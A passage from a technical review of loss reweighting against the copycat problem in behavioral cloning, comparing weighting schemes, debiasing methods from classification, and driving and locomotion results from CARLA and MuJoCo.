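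The search also favored the lowest temperatures, which make the weights most equal if errors are multiplied by the temperature and most unequal if they are divided by it. This is still an inference. Rewards varied by about 100 between runs, and an average error does not show how large the highest errors were. On HalfCheetah, where the average error is 0.0981, dividing by 0.1 makes the weights very unequal. A frame with five times the average error gets about 135 times the weight of a frame with no error. Anyone reimplementing the method should try both versions and inspect the resulting weights.

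The weights in a minibatch always add up to 1, so a frame's weight depends on which other frames are in its minibatch. Suppose errors are divided by a temperature of 0.2, and a keyframe has an error of 0.5. In a minibatch of 128 frames where all the others have no error, the keyframe gets 8.8% of the weight. If twelve others have the same error as the keyframe, it gets 4.5%. A minibatch with no keyframes has the same total weight as one with many, so ordinary frames count for more in it.

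### Loss weights or resampling

Resampling, the alternative that An and colleagues recommend, changes which frames each minibatch contains. With reweighting, a CARLA minibatch of 120 frames has about 12 keyframes, each counted five times. If training instead draws keyframes five times as often, the minibatch has about 43 keyframes and 77 ordinary frames, all counted once. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is then averaged over more keyframes, so their contribution to it is less noisy, while that of ordinary frames is slightly noisier. The extra keyframes are repeats, so resampling adds no new information.

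*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, fills half of each minibatch with examples that go against the shortcut, sampled in proportion to their weights. It draws the other half uniformly from the majority.

Another option is to discard ordinary frames, keeping all the keyframes and one in five of the others. This gives the same 5-to-1 ratio but leaves only 28% of the recording. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) compares loss weighting with discarding in a simpler setting, where only the last layer of a classifier is retrained and discarding shrinks the larger class to the size of the smaller one. Discarding led to much higher error in both classes when the layer had many parameters relative to the number of examples, but the difference disappeared as examples became plentiful. For a large driving network, this result favors keeping the ordinary frames.

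Unnormalized loss weights change the overall scale of the loss as well as the emphasis within it, a side effect that resampling avoids. With an average weight of 1.4, the gradients are on average 40% larger than with normalized weights, which acts like a higher learning rate under plain gradient descent. The effect was probably small in Wen and colleagues' experiments because they used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its step size to the typical size of the gradients. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026), which presents a method for robot arms, also uses weights of at least 1 without normalizing them and notes the change in scale.

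### Choosing the settings

Wen and colleagues tested how much the exact weight matters by varying it around the chosen value in CARLA, with the speed given. Weights of 4, 5 and 6 led to success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%, all well above the 33.0% of unweighted imitation. The differences between the three are small compared with the variation between runs of most policies in this test. Over this range, the keyframes' share of the total weight rises from 31% to 40%. On Walker2D, temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave rewards of 765, 769 and 724.

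These tests cover a fairly narrow range. The search also included weights of 3 and 10, but the paper does not give their success rates. It does mention that a high $W$ sometimes produced a policy that could not stay in its lane.

The search compared policies by their reward in the simulator. Training needs only the recording, but choosing the weight this way needs closed-loop tests. Error on held-out frames can't replace these tests, because it would have favored no weighting. When given the speed, the reweighted policy had an average squared error of 0.0154, compared with 0.0140 for the unweighted one. Error on keyframes alone would favor ever larger weights. A team working with a real car would therefore need some test drives, or would have to use a weight chosen in the simulator.

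### Why the score has to come from the shortcut

The copycat predictor is one of many ways to pick out unusual frames. Wen and colleagues tested three others in CARLA, each with a history policy:

- Bayesian changepoint detection, a general statistical method for time series, estimates where a sequence begins to follow a new pattern.
- Action-cluster frequency sorts the expert's actions into six groups, intended to match typical situations such as turning left, accelerating or parking. Frames in rarer groups receive more weight.
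- AdaBoost trains a series of history policies and gives more weight each time to the frames that the previous ones got wrong.

| Source of the weights | Success, speed given | Success, speed withheld | Average speed in km/h, given / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat predictor, step function | 43.4% | 36.8% | 14.9 / 14.4 |
| No weighting | 33.0% | 25.7% | 11.8 / 15.5 |
| Bayesian changepoint detection | 28.7% | 20.0% | 10.1 / 5.4 |
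| Action-cluster frequency | 20.3% | 14.7% | 9.2 / 3.6 |
| AdaBoost | 3.0% | 10.0% | 1.9 / 12.5 |

All three alternatives did worse than no weighting, and some of the resulting cars barely moved. When given speed as an input, the AdaBoost policy covered only about a tenth of the distance to its goals. It had fewer collisions than any other policy in the comparison, presumably because it drove so little.

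The cluster method shows most clearly how a reasonable score can select the wrong frames, because weighting by rarity can add weight to frames where copying works. If right turns are rare, every frame of a long right turn gets a high weight, although a copycat policy handles all but the first few. When a car sets off from a red light, its action falls in the same cluster as every other acceleration, so the decisive first frame gets no more weight than the frames after it.

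Changepoint detection comes closer because it also detects changes over time, and it did best of the three. However, the changes it detects are in the statistical pattern of the actions, and these may not be where a copycat predictor errs. It can mark a gradual change that the predictor would extrapolate correctly, or miss a brief tap on the brake because it resembles noise within a longer pattern.

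The methods also differ in how unequal their weights are, so the comparison does not fully isolate the choice of frames. The cluster method multiplies each frame's loss by the total number of frames divided by the number in its group. If the six groups held 50%, 30%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% of the recording, the weights would range from 2 to 50 and the effective sample size would be 30% of the frames, lower than at any setting tried for the step function. The paper describes a search over settings for its own method but none for these three. Part of their failure may come from overly unequal weights, which also hurt the copycat-based method.

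### Classifiers that learn from a biased model's mistakes

Training a model to take the shortcut and then concentrating on its mistakes was already an established idea in classification. The method most similar to the copycat predictor is *RUBi* (2019), designed for networks that answer written questions about images. Such a network can often guess from the question alone, for instance that a banana is yellow. During training, *RUBi* adds a branch that receives only the question. Like the copycat predictor, this branch lacks the input it needs to solve the task properly. *RUBi* uses the branch's output to reduce the influence of examples that the branch answers correctly. On a test built to expose this kind of guessing, *RUBi*'s accuracy was 5.94 percentage points higher than the best earlier result.

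The gain was smaller when the shortcut was a photograph's background. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen and colleagues report that *RUBi* reached 44.37% accuracy on animal pictures that included unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 42.61% for ordinary training.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, did not assume that anyone knew which part of the input held the shortcut. They relied on an observation about colored images of handwritten digits, where almost every example of a digit had the same color. Networks fitted the examples that matched this pattern early in training and the exceptions only later. So they trained two networks together and made the first one biased on purpose, with a loss that strengthens whatever it already predicts well. An example's weight in training the second network depends on both networks' current losses, $L_B$ for the biased one and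 $L_D$ for the other:

$$w=\frac{L_B}{L_B+L_D}$$

If the biased network has a loss of 2 on an example and the other network has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the biased network's loss is 0.1 instead, the weight falls to 0.17. When 99.5% of the training images followed the color pattern, this weighting raised accuracy on images with unrelated colors from 35.34% to 63.39%.

In the same experiments, the shortcut did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature, which suggests that weighting is unnecessary otherwise. Networks trained to name the color in the same images were not misled by the digit and were 99.97% accurate. A driving policy may likewise avoid copying if it can extract the reason for the expert's action more easily than the previous action.

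Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler scheme in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second classifier on data that repeats those examples several times. The weighting is a step function, with misclassification in place of the 10% threshold. On four image and text datasets, accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples rose by 16.2 percentage points on average, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2.

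Like AdaBoost, Liu and colleagues' method gives more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong, but it works, whereas AdaBoost produced cars in CARLA that hardly moved. One difference is that Liu and colleagues select the examples once, from a model they have stopped early, while AdaBoost changes the weights after every round. Liu and colleagues also compared their method with one that keeps reselecting the examples with the highest loss, and the fixed selection did much better. The AdaBoost result therefore does not rule out using a history policy's own errors to select frames once. Wen and colleagues did not test that version, but in their plot the policy's errors closely followed the copycat predictor's, so it would probably pick many of the same frames.

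The copycat predictor should still be the cleaner source of scores. A history policy can also err because a pedestrian is hard to see, or get a keyframe right because it has memorized the frame. The predictor takes no images as input, so it can't memorize them, and its errors depend only on what past actions can explain. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that methods of this family depend strongly on how well the auxiliary model captures the bias. In driving, the predictor needs enough past actions to copy as well as the policy can, or it will mark frames that a better copycat would get right.

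Recent studies have confirmed the gains in classification but also found limits. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists Liu and colleagues' method at 81.1% accuracy for the worst group in a hair-color task, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training, though overall accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the method needed group labels to choose the final model and its settings. When the researchers chose by overall accuracy instead, the method beat ordinary training only on a dataset of handwritten digits. Behavioral cloning has the same problem, since Wen and colleagues would have rejected their own method if they had judged it by average error on held-out frames.

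*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many images as it should have, yet accuracy for the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Missing the right examples seems to do more harm than including some wrong ones, although this was a single run on one dataset. For driving, this suggests that selecting too many frames is safer than selecting too few, but Wen and colleagues still chose 10% over 20% in their search.

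*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each example its own weight instead of using a sharp division. In a task where birds usually appear against a matching background, images with a mismatched background received the highest weights. Some images from the matching group also kept fairly high weights because their backgrounds looked like a mix of land and water. On three of four datasets, the method did better on the worst group than other methods that used the same amount of labeling. The softmax function also gives driving frames graded weights, but based only on the copycat's error.

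### Frames the score misses

An expert often has a good reason to repeat an action. A driver waiting at a red light keeps braking because the light is red, but the copycat predictor correctly predicts the braking by repeating the last action. These frames therefore keep a weight of 1, and a policy can fit them all without looking at the light.

This matters when the policy has made a mistake, such as creeping forward at a red light, and has to notice the light and brake again. The recording may contain hundreds of frames of a stationary car at a red light, but none of them gets extra weight to help the policy connect the light with braking. The keyframe at which the expert first stopped does, but there the car was still approaching the junction. Frames in which a driver keeps a steady speed because the gap to the next car is safe also get no extra weight.

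A change can also have a low score because it is predictable. If every stop in the recording lasts exactly two seconds and the predictor receives more than two seconds of past actions, it can learn when the driver will set off, so the score is low even if the driver was checking for traffic. In the locomotion tasks, where the action changes constantly as the legs move, the score is high when the action departs from its usual rhythm.

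The score measures how far an action differs from what past actions predict, not how much it matters for the task. Light braking that prevents a collision can score lower than a sharp but harmless steering correction. Incorrect action labels can also score highly, since past actions do not predict them.

The score also doesn't measure how hard it is to see the reason for a change. With the step function, a keyframe caused by a large truck straight ahead has the same weight as one caused by a small, distant traffic light. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found a similar gap in classification, where widely used scores depend largely on the shortcut feature and don't capture how difficult the real one is. They score the two features separately, and ordinary training on the examples selected this way outperformed leading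 methods with as little as 10% of the original data. In driving, a second score like this would have to use the images, which the copycat predictor leaves out by design.

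## Results in simulated driving and locomotion

Despite these gaps in the score, weighting helped in nearly all the tests that Wen and colleagues ran in 2021. The unweighted driving policies already included several defenses against the usual failures of behavioral cloning, so any gain from weighting is in addition to theirs. All the policies used the network of Codevilla and colleagues, which also predicts the car's speed from the image. Codevilla and colleagues added this second task to reduce inertia failures, since it pushes the network to detect visual cues such as free road ahead. The recordings also included views from two side cameras and the expert's corrections after disturbances.

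The CARLA experiments used absolute error, or L1 loss, which Codevilla and colleagues had also chosen because it tracks driving performance better than squared error. The locomotion policies minimized squared error, so they match the argument about losses more closely.

### Driving with and without a speed reading

The table gives averages over the three trained policies of each kind, with standard deviations after the ± sign. Collisions are per 100 episodes.

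| Version | Policy | Episodes completed | Collisions | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed given | Single-frame | 42.7% ± 8.7 | 48.4 ± 9.0 | 15.6 |
| Speed given | History | 33.0% ± 4.2 | 52.1 ± 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Speed given | Weighted history | 43.4% ± 0.8 | 42.6 ± 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Speed withheld | Single-frame | 9.2% ± 2.4 | 84.7 ± 4.8 | 35.2 |
| Speed withheld | History | 25.7% ± 1.0 | 60.9 ± 1.9 | 15.5 |
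| Speed withheld | Weighted history | 36.8% ± 5.8 | 45.3 ± 4.7 | 14.4 |

In the standard version, where every policy receives the car's speed, weighting recovered the ten points of success rate lost by adding the history. The weighted policy did not clearly outperform the single-frame policy, since the difference of 0.7 points is far smaller than the spread of 8.7. It had about six fewer collisions, but that difference is also within the single-frame policy's spread. Leaving out the history would have given about the same success rate.

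Wen and colleagues think this is because the observation history adds little beyond the speed reading, especially since the expert drove mostly in light traffic.

The result changes when the policy is not given the car's speed. Wen and colleagues repeated the test in *Fighting Fire with Fire* and found that the single-frame policy then usually fails by accelerating all the way along straight roads. Its average speed of 35.2 km/h is close to the scripted expert's speed on straights, but the expert slowed to around 15 km/h for turns.

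The single-frame policy scored 33.5 percentage points lower without the speed reading. Based on the table, the unweighted history policy recovered about half of that loss and the weighted one about 82%. This comparison is the better evidence that weighting lets a policy use its history, because here the weighted policy beat both alternatives by a wide margin.

Wen and colleagues do not report a weighted single-frame policy. A single-frame policy that receives the speed can also copy, so weighting might have improved it too. Without that control, it is hard to say whether the history contributed anything to the 43.4%.

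### Crashes and timeouts

Copying the previous action can cause crashes as well as stalls at green lights, the usual example of a copycat policy. A moving car that repeats its last action keeps accelerating when it should brake. In one test episode, the unweighted history policy drove into a slow car ahead, while the weighted policy slowed down in time.

The gain in the 2021 experiments seems to come entirely from fewer crashes. If every collision in the table ended its episode, the episodes that were neither successes nor collisions must have timed out. When the policy was given the car's speed, there were about 15 timeouts per 100 episodes without weighting and 14 with it. When speed was withheld, weighting raised the number from about 13 to 18. Weighting apparently did not help cars that stalled, which is surprising because the method was motivated by cars that never move off from a traffic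 light.

The later runs in *Fighting Fire with Fire* show the opposite pattern. When the policy was not given the car's speed, weighting raised the success rate from 34.1% to 41.9% and cut timeouts from 36.1 to 24.8 per 100 episodes. The remaining episodes were collisions, about 30 per 100 without weighting and 33 with it, so this time the gain came from fewer cars stalling.

Chance differences between training runs could explain the disagreement. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their random training seed. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop unnecessarily and run out of time. With three policies of each kind, the mix of crashes and timeouts may depend heavily on the seeds. The improvement in overall success is more dependable, since it appeared in both sets of runs.

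Chuang and colleagues report the same success figures as *Fighting Fire with Fire* and add tests in weather and a town absent from the training data. The policy does not receive the car's speed in any of these experiments.

| Test conditions | Traffic | Successes, history | Successes, weighted history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | Regular | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Training town and weather | Dense | 34.1 | 41.9 |
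| New weather | Regular | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| New weather | Dense | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| New town | Regular | 27.0 | 33.3 |
| New town | Dense | 15.3 | 16.3 |

Weighting helped in all six conditions, although the gain was close to zero in dense traffic in the new town. The six results are not fully independent, because each column comes from the same three trained policies. Moving to a new town reduced the number of successes by far more than weighting increased it.

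### Locomotion and a toy car

In the image-based MuJoCo tasks, softmax weights increased the history policy's reward by 25% to 33%.

| Task | Single-frame | History | Weighted history (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 601 ± 168 | 740 ± 35 | 951 ± 117 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 ± 5 | 615 ± 41 | 819 ± 96 |
| Walker2D | 481 ± 40 | 614 ± 107 | 769 ± 97 |

The step function, with the same settings as in CARLA, did almost as well on Hopper (905) but added little on Walker2D (654) and lowered the reward on HalfCheetah.

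Wen and colleagues also ran these tasks with joint readings instead of images, leaving out velocities and forces. Weighting raised the reward from 293 to 641 on Hopper, from 820 to 1,023 on HalfCheetah and from 592 to 1,460 on Walker2D. The Walker2D gain is the largest in the paper, but the reward is still below the 2,428 earned by the expert in the 2020 experiments, where the unweighted policies had the same scores as here.

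Weighting made almost no difference on Ant, a four-legged robot that Wen and colleagues added in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. The policies received joint readings with noise added to the velocities. The single-frame policy earned a reward of 4,198, compared with 2,922 for the history policy and 2,930 for the weighted history policy. History clearly hurt performance, which is the problem weighting is meant to address. However, the rewards of both history policies varied by more than 1,200 between runs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain. In the same experiments, weighting raised the reward on HalfCheetah from 639 to 1,062.

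The simplest test, ToyCar, is a straight road with one traffic light that stays red or green for random lengths of time. The car can only accelerate or brake, and must reach the other end without running a red light. After training on 1,000 expert samples, the single-frame policy succeeded in 97.2% of attempts, the history policy in 95.1% and the weighted history policy in 97.8%, averaged over five trials. The gain is small because there was little room for improvement. Weighting also eliminated a more telling failure, in which the unweighted history policy sometimes stopped at a seemingly random place and did not start again.

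### Whether the weighted policies copy less

Wen and colleagues made two further measurements to check whether weighting reduced copying, since higher scores alone do not show this. The first was the mean squared difference between each policy's actions as it drove and the actions the expert would have taken in the same positions. They could compute this at every frame in CARLA because the expert is a set of rules that can give an action for any situation. Weighting reduced this rollout error from 0.11 to 0.07 when the policy was given the speed, and from 0.40 to 0.16 when it was not.

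These errors are much larger than those on recorded driving. With speed given, the unweighted history policy's error was about eight times as high on its own driving as on held-out expert frames (0.11 against 0.0140). The weighted policy was slightly less accurate on the expert frames, but its error was about 4.5 times as high on its own driving. Part of the difference may come from how long the cars stood still. If a car stalls at a green light, its actions differ from the expert's on every frame until time runs out, so one bad decision can add hundreds of errors to the average.

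Wen and colleagues also measured how predictable each policy's own actions are, using a method similar to the one from 2020. They trained a new copycat predictor on each policy's actions and calculated its average error on held-out data from the same policy. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the gap between the unweighted policy and the expert that weighting closed.

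| Environment | Expert | History | Weighted history | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, speed given | 0.0160 | 0.0097 | 0.0119 | 35% |
| CARLA, speed withheld | 0.0160 | 0.0074 | 0.0131 | 66% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0061 | 0.0075 | 56% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0586 | 0.0900 | 79% |
| Walker2D | 0.0247 | 0.0074 | 0.0085 | 6% |

Weighting made the policies' actions less predictable than those of the unweighted policies in all five cases, but never as unpredictable as the expert's. The change in predictability is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. On Walker2D, weighting closed only 6% of the gap in predictability between the unweighted policy and the expert, but raised the reward by a quarter. Less predictable actions are also not always better, since a policy that jerks the wheel at random would have a very high prediction error. Torne and colleagues studied diffusion policies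 whose actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's, and those policies improved when training made their actions more predictable.

Chuang and colleagues provide a more direct check by replacing the earlier images with copies of the current one. Weighting reduced the share of frames in which the policy wrongly chose to stop from 40.88% to 22.96%. They also trained a small network to recover the previous action from each policy's internal features. Its error was 0.0483 for the unweighted policy and 0.0504 for the weighted one, so weighting removed very little of the information that makes copying possible. The weighted policy seems to have relied on that information less, as one would expect if it copies on some frames and responds to the road on others.

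### How much the runs can support

Three training runs are few for policies whose results vary this much between runs. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network 12 times with different random seeds and reported 38% variation in success in dense traffic, even when part of the network started from the same pretrained weights.

A rough check is to divide each difference between weighted and unweighted policies by its standard error. With three runs of each, this ratio must reach 2.8 to 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level, depending on how similar the two groups' spreads are. The ratio is about 4.2 in CARLA with speed given, 3.3 in CARLA without it, 3.0 on Hopper, 3.4 on HalfCheetah and 1.9 on Walker2D. Walker2D falls short and the other four are borderline, but it would be surprising for all five to favor weighting by chance.

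Wen and colleagues also cite the weighted policy's consistency as an advantage, because its success rate varied by only 0.8 points when it received the speed. That small variation was probably luck, since the policy's success rate varied more than that of either other policy when speed was withheld.

A more serious concern is that the weights were chosen by the reward that policies earned in evaluation. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. The history policy's spread of 4.2 points implies a random error of about 2.4 points in an average over three runs. If all six settings of the step function were equally good, the best of their six averages would come out about 3 points too high. That could explain part of the ten-point gain but not most of it. Weights of 4 and 6, which were not in the original search, still gave success rates 8 to 9 points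 above unweighted imitation.

The later runs are consistent with this. With speed withheld, the gain was 11.1 points in 2021 and 7.8 points in 2022, though random variation could also produce a difference of that size. The two later papers share authors with the first, so they are not independent replications.

Reweighting may also help less when the network handles long histories well. Wen and colleagues stacked all the images in a history and fed them to a standard image network. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in diffusion policies for robot arms, one network design often failed with long histories while another kept most of its performance.

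### Weighting in other driving experiments

A separate group found a large benefit from weighting in CARLA, using a different score. In *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight recorded routes, about half an hour of driving. Each policy received a top-down map of the road and traffic lights, the car's speed and its previous action, so it could take the shortcut of copying that action. They estimated how common each combination of steering and acceleration was in the recordings and weighted each frame by the inverse of that estimate.

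In the training town, the unweighted policy had an average driving score of 81. The weighted policy matched the expert, completing every route without running a red light. It also did much better than the unweighted policy in a second town. The averages come from four runs of each method, but the policies had trained on most of the routes in the training town.

In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, action-cluster weights failed even though they also favored rare actions. The recordings may explain the different results. On the route that Antonelo and colleagues examined in detail, the rarest action was the short burst of acceleration after a light turned green, so weighting by rarity emphasized the same moment that a copycat predictor would have picked out. Antonelo and colleagues did not measure copying, so some of the gain may have come from training more on rare actions in general.

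Giving rare frames more weight worked less well on a harder benchmark with 38 kinds of traffic situation. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) used a network that chooses among eight target speeds. Its standard training gives common speeds less weight, and removing these weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85. They attribute the lower score to the small weight given to the most common target, a speed of zero. Frames with that target include long waits at red lights, which are largely redundant, but also sudden stops for pedestrians, which are among the most important in the recording.

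Zimmerlin and colleagues then selected frames by change instead, keeping every frame where the target speed or the planned path differed noticeably from the previous frame (about 40% of the total) and a random 14% of the others. Frames with a change were thus about seven times as likely to be kept, which is similar to giving them a loss weight of 7. Training on the selected 51% of the frames, with twice as many passes through them, gave a score of 5.6 on the official test routes, compared with 5.2 for the full dataset. The discarded frames were evidently redundant, but they did not test whether discarding half of the frames at random might have worked as well.

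## What weighting costs on ordinary frames

Loss weights keep all the ordinary frames, unlike Zimmerlin and colleagues' selection, but they reduce those frames' share of the loss, so a policy may fit them less well. Wen and colleagues measured this effect in CARLA by calculating squared error separately for keyframes and ordinary frames. The table gives the errors on held-out expert driving in units of 0.01.

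| Version | Policy | Keyframes | Ordinary frames | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed given | Single-frame | 4.22 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Speed given | History | 4.81 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| Speed given | Weighted history | 3.73 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Speed withheld | Single-frame | 11.06 | 4.32 | 4.99 |
| Speed withheld | History | 7.59 | 1.44 | 2.06 |
| Speed withheld | Weighted history | 4.13 | 1.20 | 1.49 |

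### A trade-off when speed is given

When the history policy received the car's speed, weighting cut its error on keyframes by 22% and raised its error on ordinary frames by 27%. Keyframes are a tenth of the recording, so the overall errors are

$$\text{unweighted: } 0.1\times4.808+0.9\times1.016\approx1.40$$

$$\text{weighted: } 0.1\times3.731+0.9\times1.294\approx1.54$$

Better predictions on keyframes lower the overall error by 0.11, but worse predictions on ordinary frames raise it by 0.25. The weighted policy predicts the expert less accurately on average, although it completed about ten percentage points more episodes. It has the highest overall error of the three policies that received the speed, but neither of the other two drove better.

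Weighting raises the typical error on ordinary frames only slightly, from about 0.10 to 0.11 after taking square roots, on controls that range from −1 to 1. A car can usually correct a slightly wrong steering angle a moment later, but it may not be able to recover from failing to brake. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that acting correctly matters more at some frames than at others.

Counting keyframes five times reverses the order, as it does with the training errors. Training therefore seems to have worked in both cases, and the weights only moved the errors from one kind of frame to the other.

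### Lower error everywhere when speed is withheld

When the history policy did not receive the speed reading, weighting lowered its error by 46% on keyframes and also by 17% on ordinary frames. Almost two fifths of the overall improvement came from ordinary frames, even though they had less weight in training.

Training error also fell on both keyframes, from 8.19 to 4.99, and ordinary frames, from 1.50 to 1.30, so there was no trade-off between them. The unweighted average fell by 0.50, well outside the variation between runs, which was below 0.1.

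Unweighted training seems to have failed at optimization, settling on a worse solution than one it could have reached. Overfitting can't explain these errors because they are on the training frames, and neither can a network too small for the task, because the same network reached the lower error with weights.

One possible explanation is that copying reduces the loss quickly early in training, leaving most of the remaining error in a few frames that have little influence on the average gradient. The training schedule may have made this worse. Wen and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten whenever the loss had stopped falling for 5,000 steps, so a policy whose loss levelled off while it was copying would have continued training with much smaller updates. They do not report whether longer training or a different schedule would have closed the gap.

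A more basic doubt comes from the mismatch between the absolute error used in training and the squared errors that Wen and colleagues published. The two can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose one policy is off by 0.1 on each of ten frames, while another is exact on nine and off by 0.6 on the tenth:

| Policy | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.1 on every frame | 0.10 | 0.010 |
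| Off by 0.6 on one frame in ten | 0.06 | 0.036 |

Like a copycat, the second policy makes rare but large errors. Training on absolute error favors it, even though its squared error is much higher. Unweighted training in CARLA may therefore have minimized its own loss correctly and still ended with a higher squared error. The absolute errors of both policies would settle this, but the paper does not report them. The locomotion policies were trained on squared error, so they would have provided a cleaner test, but Wen and colleagues published errors by frame type only for CARLA.

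Research on classifiers shows that weights can improve optimization, though under different conditions. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that giving rare classes more weight helped stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method, reach a lower unweighted loss on some problems. It reports no improvement over ordinary training with Adam, the optimizer Wen and colleagues used. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) finds that weights help rare classes quickly and strongly early in training. If driving policies behave the same way, some of the benefit might disappear with longer training.

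Wen and colleagues make a related argument in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, where they steer training by giving the network a rough solution as an extra input. The network can still represent the shortcut, so they attribute the improvement to the path training takes. Nobody has tested this directly for loss weights. One test would be to continue training a finished weighted policy with equal weights. If its loss stayed low and it kept driving well, the weights would have been needed only to reach the better solution.

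### Weights that are too steep or too flat

The trade-off gets worse as the weights get steeper. Wen and colleagues found that very large weights made policies underfit the ordinary frames, which make up most of the recording. The policies that could not stay in their lane are an example. Lane keeping consists mostly of small, predictable steering corrections, so few of its frames score highly enough to be keyframes.

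The step function's poor result on HalfCheetah may be another case. It earned a reward of 470, compared with 615 for unweighted imitation. Wen and colleagues do not attribute this to steep weights, and the difference could be due to chance, since the reward varied by 205 between runs. The softmax function also did better on HalfCheetah with weights that were probably even steeper. The problem may instead have been the step function's sharp cutoff, which ignores differences in error between frames on the same side of it.

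Weights that are too flat do little harm, but Wen and colleagues found that they hardly change the policy. Capping the largest weight is one way to control how much the weights differ. *AttenA+* (2026), which weights robot-arm training by the speed of movement, tested several caps. A cap of 1 made all the weights equal and reproduced the unweighted result, while caps of 2 and 3 raised success rates. No single formula for the weights was best on every group of tasks.

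### Choosing a weight without driving

In CARLA, weighting improved driving whether or not the policy received the speed. But a team choosing by validation loss, the error on held-out data, would have rejected weighting when the policy received the speed and accepted it when the policy did not. The team could not tell from validation loss alone whether weighting had improved driving.

Keyframe error tracks success rate more closely than overall error does. Ranking the six policies in the first table by keyframe error gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, except that one neighboring pair is reversed. Ranking them by overall error puts the unweighted history policy with speed first, although it completed fewer episodes than the next three. Six policies are a small sample, though, and a search based on keyframe error would still favor weights that are too large.

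*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that open-loop mean squared error correlates only very weakly with driving quality in simulation. In a comparison of training choices, squared error identified the better driver in 6 of 12 cases, while a metric that counts frames with large relative errors did so in 10.

Recent studies of robot arms found the same problem with much larger networks. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained policies for a robot arm to move a chess king and tested each one in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, the policy with the lowest validation loss never succeeded. By the end of training, the validation loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%. This is partly because the loss, as in diffusion policies, measures errors in removing noise rather than errors in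 the final action. But action error did not distinguish the more successful policies either. At one stage of training, policies trained on different amounts of data all had errors of 22 to 24 millimeters, while their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, which ruled out overfitting. Policies that received a history had lower action error than policies without one, but could still perform worse. Park and Levine suggest that the cause is either copying or greater sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs, but their experiments do not show which. When they rescaled the inputs without changing the information in them, the resulting policies had almost identical losses but very different success rates.

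In Park and Levine's experiments, error tracked performance better when it was measured in the states the policy itself reached. Wen and colleagues measured this kind of error in CARLA rollouts. It was lower for the weighted policy, which also performed better, both with and without speed, but measuring it requires closed-loop tests.

### Failures that no recording contains

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with success in 930 trials in which a real robot arm had to put a ball in a basket. Within each type of policy, lower action error went with higher success, but error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. Across types, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success, and the type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

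In 96% of that policy's trials, the arm never left its resting position. Cowling compares this to the inertia problem in driving. The recordings began with a short wait before the demonstrator moved, and during that wait the correct prediction was to hold still. A policy can therefore score well on the held-out recordings of that wait by staying still, but those recordings never show the arm waiting long after it should have started.

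Cowling then removed the initial wait from the training data, which is equivalent to giving those frames a weight of zero. Success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, but errors on held-out data also rose slightly. The held-out errors therefore did not reflect the improvement, though they are not strictly comparable because they come from different frames. Copying may not be the whole explanation, because the room was darker in the tests than in the recordings. In brighter light, the policies trained with the wait started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2 of 50.

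For another policy type in the study, lower held-out error still went with higher success in trials where the arm had started to move. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that success always rose as error fell.

### Better open-loop measures

Some error measures predict success better because they focus on the moments that decide it. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent watch each demonstration and mark the parts where precision matters, such as a grasp. They measured error only in those parts, adjusting for small timing differences and for how the robot executes its predictions. Across 27 policies, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. Most of the gain came from restricting the error to the marked parts, which gave −0.78 without the other adjustments.

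This supports the idea behind keyframes, but it doesn't give a safe way to choose their weight. The 27 policies differed in features such as network design and amount of data, but not in their loss weights. A policy trained with very steep weights could do well in the marked parts and fail between them. Huang and colleagues also warn that their measure is less suitable for tasks that depend on memory, where a policy most needs its observation history.

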